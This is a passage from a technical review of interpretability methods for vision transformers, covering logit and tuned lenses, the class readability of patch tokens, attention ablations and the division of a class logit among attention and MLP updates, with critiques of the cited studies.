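$$p^{\,b} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{final}}\big(A_b\,x_{\text{CLS}}^{\,b} + t_b\big) + d\Big)$$

where $W$ and $d$ are the class head's weights and biases. The vector can cancel a shared offset such as the advantage of "piano", and the matrix can move information into the directions that the head reads. Belrose and colleagues start with $A_b$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the token unchanged, and keep the network and its output matrix frozen. Training then minimizes

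$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_c p_c^{\text{final}} \log \frac{p_c^{\text{final}}}{p_c^{\,b}}\right]$$

This is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the readout's probabilities are from the network's final ones. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next word better in all the model families tested.

A tuned lens is also trained to predict the network's own output, rather than the correct labels used to train an ordinary probe. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the lens is trained to predict "dog". Belrose and colleagues argue that this training does not reward the lens for learning more about the labels than the network itself has learned.

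In an image classifier, the lens and a probe would differ mainly in their target. For the 48-layer GPT-2, $A_b$ has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new output matrix would have 80 million. For ViT-B/16, $A_b$ would have 590,000 entries and a new output matrix 768,000, so the lens would be almost as flexible as a probe. With a 100-class head, it could be just as flexible. If the 100 class embeddings are linearly independent, any probe matrix can be written as $WA_b$ for some $A_b$, and only the normalization would still distinguish the lens from that probe.

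There appears to be no published tuned lens for ViT image classifiers, and the closest results come from related systems. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens inside language models that accept pictures, using 2,000 images (about 1.15 million image tokens). The tuned lens did better than the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one model and did worse in the other three. Those models predict text, so an image classifier could behave differently.

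*TOAST* (2024) is closer in architecture but has a different purpose. It replaces a single block with a linear map to make ViTs smaller, and keeps the pretrained ImageNet head. In one of the four models tested, replacing layer 11 reduced accuracy by 47%, while in DeiT-S, replacing any of the late layers reduced it by only about 1%. In some ViTs, a linear map is therefore a poor substitute for even one late block. One reason may be that a map applied to one token at a time cannot bring in information from other tokens, as attention does. A tuned lens on the CLS token would have the same limit, so it could not recover evidence that was still in the patch tokens.

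The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) objects that this may obscure intermediate steps. It cites evidence that the tuned lens skips more of them than the logit lens does. If an image's CLS token first read as "wolf" and then as "husky", a tuned lens might give "husky" at both depths, which would predict the output well but miss the change.

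### The order in which the top classes settle

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* makes a related objection, that the tuned lens could obscure changes among the lower-ranked classes. It uses the plain class-head readout to find the layer at which each place in the ranking stops changing. The $k$-th saturation layer, $l^k$, is the earliest layer from which the class in $k$-th place stays the same through the final layer. For the top class this is $l^1$, which is 9 in the opening example if the correct class is also the final prediction.

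The researchers ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 images through a ViT-L/16 with 24 blocks and an ImageNet head, and examined the top five places in the network's class ranking. The measure uses the network's own final ranking, whether right or wrong, and ignores the CIFAR-10 labels. On average, the places settled in order, from first to fifth.

To measure how consistent this order is, the appendix uses a strict version of Kendall's coefficient. It compares every pair of places that settle before the last layer. A pair is concordant if the higher place settles in an earlier layer, and discordant if it settles in a later layer or the same one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

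$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The average coefficient for ViT-L/16 was 0.149, with a standard error of 0.007. That corresponds to about 57% of pairs in strict order, with the rest tied or reversed. The coefficient was above zero in 58.94% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the saturation layers within each case, they found that such a value would be expected by chance less than once in 1,000 shuffles (p < 0.001). The order is therefore a real tendency in these data, though individual images often depart from it.

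The choice of images may account for some of the tendency. The study included only cases in which the top class settled within the first 85% of the layers, or by layer 20 of 24. It set no such limit for the lower places, so the selection favours cases in which the top class settles early. The shuffling test doesn't remove this effect because it uses the cases already selected.

An untrained GPT-2 with random weights also showed the order, with a coefficient of 0.082. The study takes this as a sign that the order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture. The order may also arise partly for a simpler reason. The highest of many scores tend to be further apart than the ones just below them, so a small change between layers is more likely to reorder the lower ones.

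*Looking Beyond The Top-1* proposes that the network works on one place at a time and switches to the next once a place has settled. As evidence, it reports that a simple classifier can predict from the CLS token which place the network is working on with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers also took pairs of images with the same final prediction, one of which settled much earlier, and copied the early image's CLS token into the next layer of the other image's run. The top class in the second run often settled at the layer where the token was inserted if the token came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never did if it came from an earlier layer.

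Part of that contrast follows from the definition of the saturation layer, because a token from that layer already has the final class in first place and a token from the layer just before does not. The experiment shows that the copied prediction often persists through the remaining layers even though the patch tokens come from a different image, but it is weaker evidence for a switch between tasks.

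### Blurred and noisy images

Fine-tuning can also change the depth at which the readout first gives the correct class. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in a ViT-B/16 in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They made six damaged versions of a set of 10,000 ImageNet validation images, three with different strengths of blur and three with different strengths of noise, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version. They tested the models on 1,000 new images with each type of damage. On blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the model trained on the strongest blur. Training on one type of damage hardly helped with the other.

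The researchers applied the class head to the CLS token at every layer and recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest logit. On average, this layer came earlier in the fine-tuned models than in the original, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. The average probability of the correct class started at about the same level in all the models, but in the middle-to-late layers it tended to become higher in the models trained on the strongest damage than in the others.

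The average first layer includes only images for which the model gives the correct class at some layer. Gaining images can therefore change the average even if the layer stays the same for all the others. Suppose the original model reaches the correct class in six images, always at layer 9, and never reaches it in two harder ones. A fine-tuned model gets the same six right at layer 9 and the harder two at layer 12. The average rises from 9 to 9.75, so the fine-tuned model appears slower, although the only change is that it gets two more images right. If harder images do tend to come late, this selection would hide part of the shift that Gao and colleagues found, and the true shift could be larger than they report.

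Other features of the measure could exaggerate the shift. An image counts even if the correct class leads at one layer and then loses the lead, as at block 7 in the opening example, so a brief early lead lowers the average without improving the final prediction. Fine-tuning may also have changed the class head along with the blocks, and the correct class could then appear earlier because the new head reads the middle layers better, even if their tokens contain no more information about the class. Applying the original head to the fine-tuned model's tokens, for images that both models classify correctly at the last layer, would help separate these explanations.

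## Class evidence in the patch tokens

In all seven classifiers that Vilas and colleagues tested, the class head, applied after the last block, ranked the correct class first for more than half of the patch tokens. The CLS token gets all its information about the image from the patch tokens, but this doesn't guarantee that the class head can read them directly.

### What training asks of a patch token

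Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures how much a small change in each number would change the loss. In a classifier whose head takes only the CLS token, this gradient is zero for the final patch tokens. The last block still computes these tokens, but *The Explainability Illusion* notes that training adjusts the block's weights only according to their effect on the CLS token.

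The patch tokens one block earlier do affect the loss, through the last attention layer. Let $\alpha_{hj}$ be the weight that attention head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it updates the CLS token, and let $M_h$ combine that head's value matrix with its share of the output matrix. Leaving out bias terms, the last attention update of the CLS token is

$$a_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{hj}\, M_h\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{11})$$

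Patch token $j$ influences this sum through the vector it contributes and, through its key, by changing the weight $\alpha_{hj}$. A short calculation shows why the resulting gradient need not push it towards a class embedding. If we ignore the last MLP layer and the final normalization, the token adds this much to the logit of class $c$ through head $h$:

$$\alpha_{hj}\; w_c \cdot M_h\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{11}) = \alpha_{hj}\,\big(M_h^{\top} w_c\big) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{11})$$

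The evidence that a patch token supplies to the CLS token for class $c$ depends on how well the patch token matches $M_h^{\top} w_c$, but the readout compares it with the class template $w_c$. Suppose that the zebra template is (1, 0) and that $M_h$ swaps the two coordinates. A normalized patch token of (0, 5) then gives the CLS token strong evidence for "zebra", but its readout gives "zebra" a logit of 0. In principle, a network could classify perfectly even if the class head could not read its patch tokens at any depth.

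*The Explainability Illusion* reads classifiers of this kind at the second-to-last layer by default because of the missing gradient. Most published identifiability rates instead come from the last block, so they describe tokens that the loss did not directly shape.

### How often the readout is right

Vilas and colleagues sampled five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. The table gives their results for the last block, with the identifiability rate in the second column.

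| Model | Patch tokens with the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Images the model classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, average pooling | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 (24 blocks) | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| ViT-B/16, cleaner pre-training labels (MIIL) | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
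| ViT with a refinement module | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | – | – |

All seven rates are far above chance, although the CIFAR-100 model has only 100 classes to rank. A high rate is expected for the model with the refinement module, which aligns the intermediate tokens with the class embeddings. But the MIIL model has no such module, and its rate is within about one point. Patch tokens can therefore become highly readable without being trained for it. The table has only one model of each kind, so it cannot show how much the pre-training labels contributed.

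*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reported the first result of this kind a year earlier. It applied the class head of a ViT-B/16 to one patch position at a time in the last layer and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the positions, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. The best position reached 80.16%. That position is the same for every image, so the figure involves much less selection than the third column of the table.

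Average accuracy over positions and the identifiability rate are the same quantity, but the two studies report values for ViT-B/16 that differ by almost nine points (75.75% and 67.04%). Harder images probably don't explain the difference, since the model in the later study classified its images slightly more accurately. The studies may have used different trained weights or treated the final normalization differently.

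*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* suggests why patch tokens become readable with the class head even though the loss doesn't use them. The last attention layer has to bring information from the whole image to the CLS token, and it applies the same weights to every token. If a patch token's query resembles the CLS token's, the patch token collects much the same mixture of values. The paper calls this a learned global pooling. It also describes a change in what features respond to across layers. One feature in layer 5 is strong on patches of gravel and weak on the lizard lying on it, while a last-layer feature for shopping carts is active fairly evenly across the image.

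If the last block writes a summary of the image into every patch token, local detail should become harder to read. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 to detect whether a patch overlaps a boundary in the image. The probes' average precision (higher is better) was 0.833 at layer 5, 0.803 at layer 8 and 0.617 at layer 12. A network with random weights reached 0.593 at layer 12, so little of the learned boundary information was still available to a linear probe. Information about distance from the camera was better preserved. The average error of the distance probes rose from 0.88 metres at layer 8 to 0.99 at layer 12, compared with 1.09 for random weights. The training loss of a CLS-based classifier does not penalize the final patch tokens for losing this detail.

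However, the pooling is incomplete, and the readouts of patches in the same image often differ. For ViT-B/16, the second and third columns of the table are 67% and 97%. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* concludes that all tokens contain roughly identical information after the last layer, but then the readouts of one image's patches would mostly be right or wrong together, and the two columns would be close.

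### Why average pooling gives the lowest rate

The ViT-B/16 with average pooling is the only model in the table whose head takes all the final patch tokens as input, and its rate is the lowest. The gradient helps to explain this. Let $y_i$ be a normalized patch token, $N$ the number of patches, $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With the usual cross-entropy loss and normalization before the averaging,

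$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}(p_k - t_k)\,w_k$$

The right-hand side is the same for every patch, so a patch of zebra stripes and a patch of empty sky receive the same gradient. That gradient shrinks as the average becomes confidently correct, leaving almost no training signal to correct a patch whose own top class is wrong.

A CLS-based network has to gather its evidence in the last attention layer, and the weights, which all tokens share, copy much of the result into the patch tokens. A pooled network can combine evidence by averaging the patch tokens after the last block, so individual patches can stay different. Its patch tokens can therefore be harder to read one at a time, even though they are included in the loss.

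This account fits the architecture, but the evidence for it is a 15-point difference between two trained models, which may also differ in other ways. If the pooled model normalizes after averaging rather than before, its head is also less suited to single tokens, which could lower the rate for a purely technical reason.

### One correct patch among 49

ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into 7 rows of 7 patches. In 95.58% of images, the class head ranked the correct class first for at least one of these 49 patch tokens, although the model classified only 81.71% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that some patch tokens retain information about the correct class even when the model misclassifies the image.

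Such tokens are common. The model misclassified 18.29% of images. Even if every correctly classified image had at least one correct patch, misclassified images with a correct patch would still make up 13.87% of all images, which is 76% of the misclassified group.

As with similar dog breeds, some of these patches may be right only by luck. In one of the study's examples, the model labels an impala as an ibex. Suppose the tokens encode only that the animal is a horned grazer, and the readout picks at random among ten similar classes. If the 49 picks were independent, "impala" would come first in at least one patch in 99% of images. Neighbouring patches have much in common, so the picks would not be independent, but even five independent picks would include "impala" 41% of the time. "Gazelle" would appear just as often, and its appearance would not be evidence that the network had recognized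 a gazelle.

The figures in the table are consistent with some effect of this kind. The MIIL model has the highest accuracy but the lowest share of images with a correct patch, while the pooled model has the second-lowest accuracy and the highest share. The MIIL model's patches agree with each other more. Among images with at least one correct patch, the average proportion of correct patches is 82% for the MIIL model and 53% for the pooled one (the second column divided by the third). When an image's patches disagree more, they have more distinct top classes, so the correct class is more likely to be among them.

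The final CLS token also contains more information about misclassified images than its top class shows. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, the normal output of ViT-B/16 had the correct class among its top five for 97.16% of images. Vilas and colleagues found at least one correct patch in 97.45% of images for the same architecture. The image samples differ, so the match may be partly accidental, but the 97.45% figure alone is no reason to think that the patches hold class information missing from the CLS token.

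A fair test would give a wrong class as many chances as the correct class to rank first in a patch. For each misclassified image, one could compare the correct class with the wrong class ranked just below it by the final CLS token, leaving out the predicted class. If the correct class ranked first in at least one patch for clearly more images than the wrong class did, the patches would hold class evidence that was lost from the final CLS token.

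### Cutting the attention between tokens

To find out where the patch tokens get their class information, Vilas and colleagues set every attention weight from one patch token to another in ViT-B/32 to zero. Each patch token could then draw only on itself and the CLS token. The identifiability rate after the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is practically chance. They conclude that patch tokens cannot develop readable class information in isolation.

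The size of the fall suggests that the cut disrupted the network's processing as well as withholding information. A 32 by 32 pixel patch showing zebra stripes contains some evidence about the class, so a working network given only that patch should do better than guessing. In this network, the attention layers normally add a weighted average over 50 tokens. With 48 of the weights at zero, the update either shrinks or, if the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1, consists mainly of the patch's own values. Either way, the next layers receive tokens unlike any they processed in training. The experiment shows that this trained network depends on attention between patches, but it does not measure how much class information one patch can provide.

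In a second experiment, the researchers removed the attention weights between the patch tokens and the CLS token, and the identifiability rate of the patch tokens did not change. The unusual inputs this creates for later layers do not undermine the result, because damage to the network would probably have changed the rate. The patch tokens therefore do not get their readable class information from the CLS token, so their readouts do not merely repeat a decision already made there.

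*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports a related experiment on ViT-B/16. The researchers left the CLS token out of layers 1 to 11, so patch tokens attended only to each other, and inserted it at layer 12. Its value was the same for every image because they had computed it by running the CLS token through the network without any patches. The network still classified 78.61% of the validation images correctly, 5.6 percentage points below normal. One layer is therefore enough to collect most of the evidence the classifier needs from the patch tokens.

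The paper takes this as evidence that the CLS token captures global information mostly at the last layer. The result supports only the weaker claim that the CLS token can do without the earlier layers. In an intact ViT-B/16, the correct class already ranks high on average in the CLS token by layer 5, so the token does collect some information earlier, even if the last layer could make up for most of its loss.

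### Removing the object or its surroundings

Patch tokens depend on other patches, but the attention cuts do not show which ones. To find out, Vilas and colleagues deleted tokens from the input of ViT-B/32 after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. They deleted either the object tokens or the background tokens, which they call context tokens, and measured the identifiability rate of the remaining tokens in the last block.

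| Tokens measured | Complete image | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background tokens | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Object tokens are less readable without their surroundings, so the background contributes to their class evidence. Background tokens are less readable without the object, which suggests that they normally receive information from the object. Even without the object, however, they remain hundreds of times more readable than chance. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class embeddings have come to include the typical surroundings of each class.

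The two deletions remove different numbers of tokens, which affects the comparison between them. If every token is either object or background, the overall rate of 60.73% implies that about 29% of tokens, or 14 of the 49, lie on the object. Removing the background then deletes about 35 tokens on average and lowers the object tokens' rate by 27 points. Removing the object deletes about 14 and lowers the background tokens' rate by 18 points. Removing the background therefore causes the larger total loss, but removing the object causes a larger loss per deleted token (1.3 points compared with 0.8).

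The network was also trained only on full sequences, so part of each loss in accuracy could come from the shorter sequence rather than from the deleted content. A shorter sequence does not always lower accuracy, though. In another test of ViT-B/32, the same researchers deleted patch tokens starting with the least important, and accuracy held up or improved until 60% were gone. Removing the whole background deletes more than 60% of the tokens on average, including useful ones. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the loss is specific to the object or the background.

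Until someone runs that control, the rates that remain after the deletion are stronger evidence than the losses. An unfamiliar input can explain a drop in accuracy, but not why the correct class still ranks first out of 1,000 for 38.68% of background tokens. It is better to treat the losses as upper limits on what the deleted content contributed.

Even the remaining rate may be partly due to the object itself, since some background tokens may come from 32-pixel patches on the outline, which cover both object and background. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* masked objects by their bounding boxes, which leaves fewer object pixels but usually hides some of the background too. ViTs were still consistently better than convolutional networks at classifying the backgrounds alone. Those images came from the ImageNet training set, so the networks may have remembered some of the backgrounds rather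 than learned what usually surrounds a class.

### Object tokens become readable first

Vilas and colleagues also used the object outlines to track object and background tokens through the blocks. The average identifiability score rises earlier and reaches higher values for object tokens than for background tokens, though both groups have high scores in the deeper blocks. Consistent with this, attention updates in the early and middle blocks raise the correct class's logit in a larger share of object tokens than of background tokens.

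Object and background tokens converge more closely in score than in how often they rank the correct class first. In the complete images, object tokens still rank it first 16 percentage points more often than background tokens after the last block of ViT-B/32. Much of this difference is not visible in the score, because a background token that ranks the correct class tenth still scores 0.99.

Vilas and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the late rise in background tokens. Attention may carry class information from the object to the background, or the class embeddings may respond to the background itself. The deletion experiment supports a mixture of the two. Background tokens reach 56 points in complete images and about 39 without the object, so evidence in the background can account for most of the rate, and at most 18 points depend on the object.

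The depth of a readout therefore affects how to interpret it as a map. If a background patch ranks "zebra" first after the last block, the reason may be that the patch shows savannah grass or that it received evidence from the zebra, and the label is the same in both cases. A high class rank at a position does not show that the object is there. *The Explainability Illusion* found that in some classifiers the object tokens score lower for the correct class than the background tokens.

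### Keeping patches tied to their place

The mixing of object and background depends partly on how the network handles position. *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual position embeddings with fixed limits on attention. The method is meant to let ViTs process larger images than those used in training, but it also changes what the readout shows in the patch tokens.

In each layer of a ViT-B/16, eight of the twelve attention heads can look in only one direction from the patch they update, such as up, left or diagonally down. Their field of view is 180, 90 or 45 degrees wide, depending on the version. The other four heads can attend to the whole image. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the attention weight in one head is

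$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} - F_{ij}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key. If $j$ is within the field of view, $F_{ij}$ is the distance between the patches multiplied by a constant for that head and layer. Outside the field of view, $F_{ij}$ is infinite, which makes the weight zero. The CLS token is visible from every position.

Fuller and colleagues trained models with LookHere and seven other position encodings on ImageNet for 150 epochs, using the same set of training configurations for each. They applied the trained classifier to individual patch tokens and used the top classes as a map of the image. Their classifier is an MLP rather than a single linear layer, so this method is similar but not identical to the class-head readout. In a photograph of an armed officer, the LookHere model's patch predictions separate the rifle,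 bulletproof vest, helmet and holster.

The researchers scored the maps on ImageNet-S, which outlines objects in about 12,000 validation images, using mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the area where prediction and label overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results over classes. Labelling background patches "zebra" in a zebra image lowers this score, even though it raises a plain identifiability rate. LookHere scored at least 22% higher than 2D-RoPE, a common encoding that rotates queries and keys according to their positions.

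The best LookHere model was also more accurate, classifying 81.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 80.4% for the best 2D-RoPE model. A ViT can therefore classify well without spreading its class evidence over the background.

Fuller and colleagues' best explanation is that restricted attention prevents a collapse in the deeper layers, where the heads of ordinary ViTs come to attend in similar ways and patch tokens lose their connection to their original places. Measurements showed that LookHere's heads remained more varied, which supports the first part of this explanation.

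2D-ALiBi, another encoding tested, penalizes distance as LookHere does but does not restrict direction, so comparing the two with linear probes helps to separate the effects of direction and distance. On Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes, linear probes on the patch tokens scored 48.4% mean intersection over union with 2D-ALiBi and between 55.0% and 55.5% with the three versions of LookHere. On ADE20k, which covers more varied scenes, the scores were 26.2% and between 32.4% and 32.7%. The directional limits therefore seem to improve the local information in the patch tokens themselves, not only its match with the class head.

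Blocking attention between patches in an already trained ViT-B/32 reduced the readout to chance, but LookHere limited attention from the start of training, and its patch tokens followed the objects more closely. This shows that patch tokens can be readable without unrestricted attention in every head, provided that the network learns under the same limits. LookHere's limits were much milder than the cut in ViT-B/32, since four heads could still attend everywhere, so the result doesn't show that isolated patches would be readable.

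## What attention and MLP updates add to the class logit

Comparing the readouts before and after a block shows how much a class's logit changed, but not whether attention or the MLP changed it. To separate the two, a researcher can take the dot product of the class embedding with the vector that each layer adds to the token. Vilas and colleagues compared attention and MLP layers this way, and later studies used other methods. Most of the evidence suggests that the CLS token gains its class information mainly through attention, but the results for the last few MLPs conflict.

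### Dividing a logit among the updates

With the final normalization, the readout is a constant $k_c$ plus a term that depends on the token, $\frac{1}{\sigma}(g \odot w_c)\cdot(x-\mu)$. Subtracting the mean from the token changes this dot product in the same way as subtracting the mean from the template. Let $\hat w_c$ be $g \odot w_c$ minus the average of its own entries. The network's logit for class $c$ is then

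$$s_c = k_c + \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\hat w_c \cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12}$$

The final token is its starting value plus all the updates, so the logit splits into one term for each of them:

$$s_c = k_c + \frac{\hat w_c \cdot x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{0}}{\sigma} + \sum_{b=1}^{12}\left(\frac{\hat w_c \cdot a_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{b}}{\sigma} + \frac{\hat w_c \cdot m_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{b}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Each term in the sum is one update's share of the logit, and the shares add up exactly. They do so because a ViT normalizes a token before each layer, then adds the layer's output to the unnormalized token. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) notes that this "pre-norm" arrangement lets every layer write its output directly into the residual stream. The original transformer normalized after each addition, so every later layer rescaled what the earlier ones had added.

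An attention update's share of the class logit can be divided further, because the update is a sum over attention heads and over the tokens that each head attends to. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) used this sum to divide the output of the image-caption network CLIP among layers, heads and token positions. For ViT-B/16, the same division gives 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 attention terms (layers × heads × tokens) and 12 MLP terms.

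The division treats $\sigma$ as fixed, although $\sigma$ depends on the whole token and therefore on every update. Suppose that before a block, $\hat w_c \cdot x$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 1, so the readout without $k_c$ is 2. Attention then adds 3 to the dot product, the MLP adds 1, and $\sigma$ rises to 2. The new readout is (2 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 3. Attention's share is 1.5 and the MLP's is 0.5, for a total of 2, but the readout rises by only 1 because the old stream's contribution falls from 2 to 1 when $\sigma$ doubles.

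An update at a right angle to the template has a share of zero, but it can still lower a positive logit by making the token larger. Because of rescaling, an update's share can also differ from the effect of removing it. If deleting the attention update in the example brought the standard deviation back to 1, the readout would be (2 + 1) / 1 = 3, the same as before, even though attention's share was 1.5. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) deletes parts of image networks and measures the fall in the logit for convolutional networks, but the fall in accuracy for transformers, because layer normalization can hide a change in the logits that still affects the decision.

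A share also covers only the direct path from a layer to the class head. A layer in block 3 might detect edges that later layers need to recognize a zebra, yet add nothing in the direction of the zebra template. Its direct share would be zero, and its indirect effect would be counted in the later layers' shares.

### Measuring against a rival class

An update can raise the logit for "zebra" and still make "zebra" less likely. If it adds 3 to "zebra" and 4 to "horse", the network moves towards "horse". For this reason the difference between two logits is often more informative than either one. Update $u$ contributes

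$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\hat w_c - \hat w_r)\cdot u$$

to the lead of class $c$ over rival $r$. In the example, with $\sigma = 1$, this is −1. The lead is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the share has a meaning that a share of a single logit lacks. A vector added to all the class embeddings cancels out as well.

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a difference between two scores to study BEiT, a vision transformer that predicts codes from a fixed visual vocabulary. The paper looks for the parts of the network that push the prediction towards completing a shape as a convex figure rather than a concave background. It multiplies each attention head's output by the matrix that scores the codes, then subtracts the score for the "ground" completion from the score for the "figure" completion. The difference is zero for a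 head that raises both scores equally.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, also use the target's logit difference to decide which connections in a ViT to keep. They prefer it to comparing the full output distributions because it relates directly to the decision boundary.

An update's contribution to the difference between two class logits depends on which class is used for comparison. Suppose one update responds to stripes and adds 3 to the "zebra" logit only, while another responds to animals and adds 3 to both "zebra" and "horse". Both updates increase the difference between "zebra" and "piano" by 3, but only the first increases the difference between "zebra" and "horse". The second-ranked class is a natural comparison for explaining a close decision, whereas comparing with the average logit over all classes gives more weight to updates that establish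 the broad category.

### Which layers raise the correct class

Vilas and colleagues' first measure, the class similarity change rate, is the proportion of tokens for which the correct class's logit is higher in a layer's output than in its input. They did not calculate each layer's exact share of the logit.

Attention layers scored above chance in at least some blocks of every model, and their rates were generally higher for the CLS token than for patch tokens. This is expected, since the CLS token gets all its information about the image through attention. The rate for MLP layers peaked around the second-to-last block, except in the model with average pooling, and was otherwise below chance.

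The meaning of these rates depends on whether "output" is the update alone or the token after the addition. The formula compares $E \cdot O(X)^{\top}$ with $E \cdot X^{\top}$, where $E$ contains the class embeddings, $X$ the input tokens and $O(X)$ the layer's output. The appendix uses $o$ for the vector that a layer adds to the stream, which suggests that the comparison uses the update alone, but "output tokens" in the main text could mean either. The instructions for the code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, name a script that saves the projections and refer to separate notebooks for the results, but don't specify which vector the comparison uses.

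If the measure uses the update alone, it can be wrong in both directions:

| Correct class's logit in the stream | In the update | In their sum | Verdict of the measure | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 | no increase | rises by 2 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | increase | falls by 1 |

The below-chance rates for MLPs would then be weak evidence that these layers lower the correct class's logit, because an update can add to a logit that is already high in the stream and still have a lower logit on its own. But the late peak would be stronger evidence than the measure's name suggests, because if a token's logit was already positive, the MLP's update would have to more than double it to count as an increase.

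If the measure uses the sum, the same figures mean that MLPs lower the correct class's logit in most tokens at most depths. This fits less easily with class identifiability scores that rise through the network, although attention could more than make up for the loss, or the logits of rival classes could fall further. Counting the tokens for which $w_c \cdot u$ is positive would remove the ambiguity. Counting those in which the update increases the correct class's logit lead over a rival class would be even better.

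The earlier comparison of attention's effect on object and background tokens uses the same measure, but the ambiguity probably doesn't reverse its result. Object tokens become readable earlier, so their streams probably have higher logits for the correct class, and an update compared on its own would be less likely to exceed them.

### When the stream adopts a layer's prediction

A second measure tests whether an update's top class becomes the token's top class. Vilas and colleagues compared the stream's top class after each block with the top classes of the attention update, the MLP update and the stream before the block. If it matched none of them, they counted the prediction as a new composite. A composite can arise when a class ranks second in several vectors but first in their sum.

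In early blocks, most predictions were composites. In later blocks, the stream's top class matched an update's top class more often. Matches with attention updates were most frequent in the last block, while matches with MLP updates peaked in block 11 of the 12-block models with a CLS-based head. In the 24-block ViT-L/16, the MLP peak was closer to the end. The pooled model was again an exception, with its MLP peak in the last block.

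A match doesn't prove that the update decided the outcome. If "zebra" ranks first in the old stream, the attention update and the MLP update, it will also rank first in the new stream, and removing any one of the three might not change that. A large update in which "horse" ranks second could also determine the final ranking without producing a match. Measuring each component's share of the top class's lead would distinguish these cases.

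Vilas and colleagues suggest that the pooled model's peak comes later because it is the only model whose last MLP can influence the classification. That holds for patch tokens but not for the CLS token, which passes through the last MLP like every other token:

$$x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12} = \tilde{x}_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{\,12} + m_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12}$$

The update $m_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12}$ contributes $\hat w_c \cdot m_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{12} / \sigma$ to the class logit, so the last MLP of a CLS-based model can change the prediction, although its updates to the patch tokens cannot. The last MLP whose patch updates can affect the output is in block 11, because attention in block 12 can carry them into the CLS token.

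For the same reason, the last attention layer's updates to the patch tokens don't affect a CLS-based model's output. In ViT-B/32, 49 of the 50 tokens are patch tokens, so a last-block peak measured across all tokens mostly reflects updates that the classifier never uses.

### Weights as keys and values

The measures so far describe updates for particular images, but the weights that produce the updates can also be compared with the class embeddings without any image. Vilas and colleagues adopted an interpretation from research on language models, in which each layer contains many pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The key detects a pattern in the input, and the value is what the layer adds when that pattern is found.

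In an MLP layer this is a direct rewriting of the arithmetic. The first weight matrix of ViT-B/16 has 3,072 columns, $k_1$ to $k_{3072}$, and the second has 3,072 rows, $v_1$ to $v_{3072}$. For a normalized token $y$, leaving out biases, the update is

$$m = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} \mathrm{GELU}(k_j \cdot y)\; v_j$$

GELU, the nonlinearity between the two matrices, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings clearly negative ones close to zero. If a token's dot product with a key is 2, the layer adds about 1.95 times the corresponding value, and if it is −2, the layer adds about −0.05 times that value. So a value vector with a high dot product with the zebra template raises the zebra logit whenever the token matches its key.

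Vilas and colleagues multiplied the value vectors by the class embeddings and list the top classes for some of them. These examples come from the MLP in layer 11:

| Model | Value vector | Classes with the highest logits |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32 | 35 | rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard, holster |
| ViT-B/32 | 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
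| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Many of the groups combine classes that look different but occur together, such as a spider and its web or a revolver and its holster. The water buffalo among the boats may also reflect a shared setting. The catamaran among the rodents has no obvious explanation.

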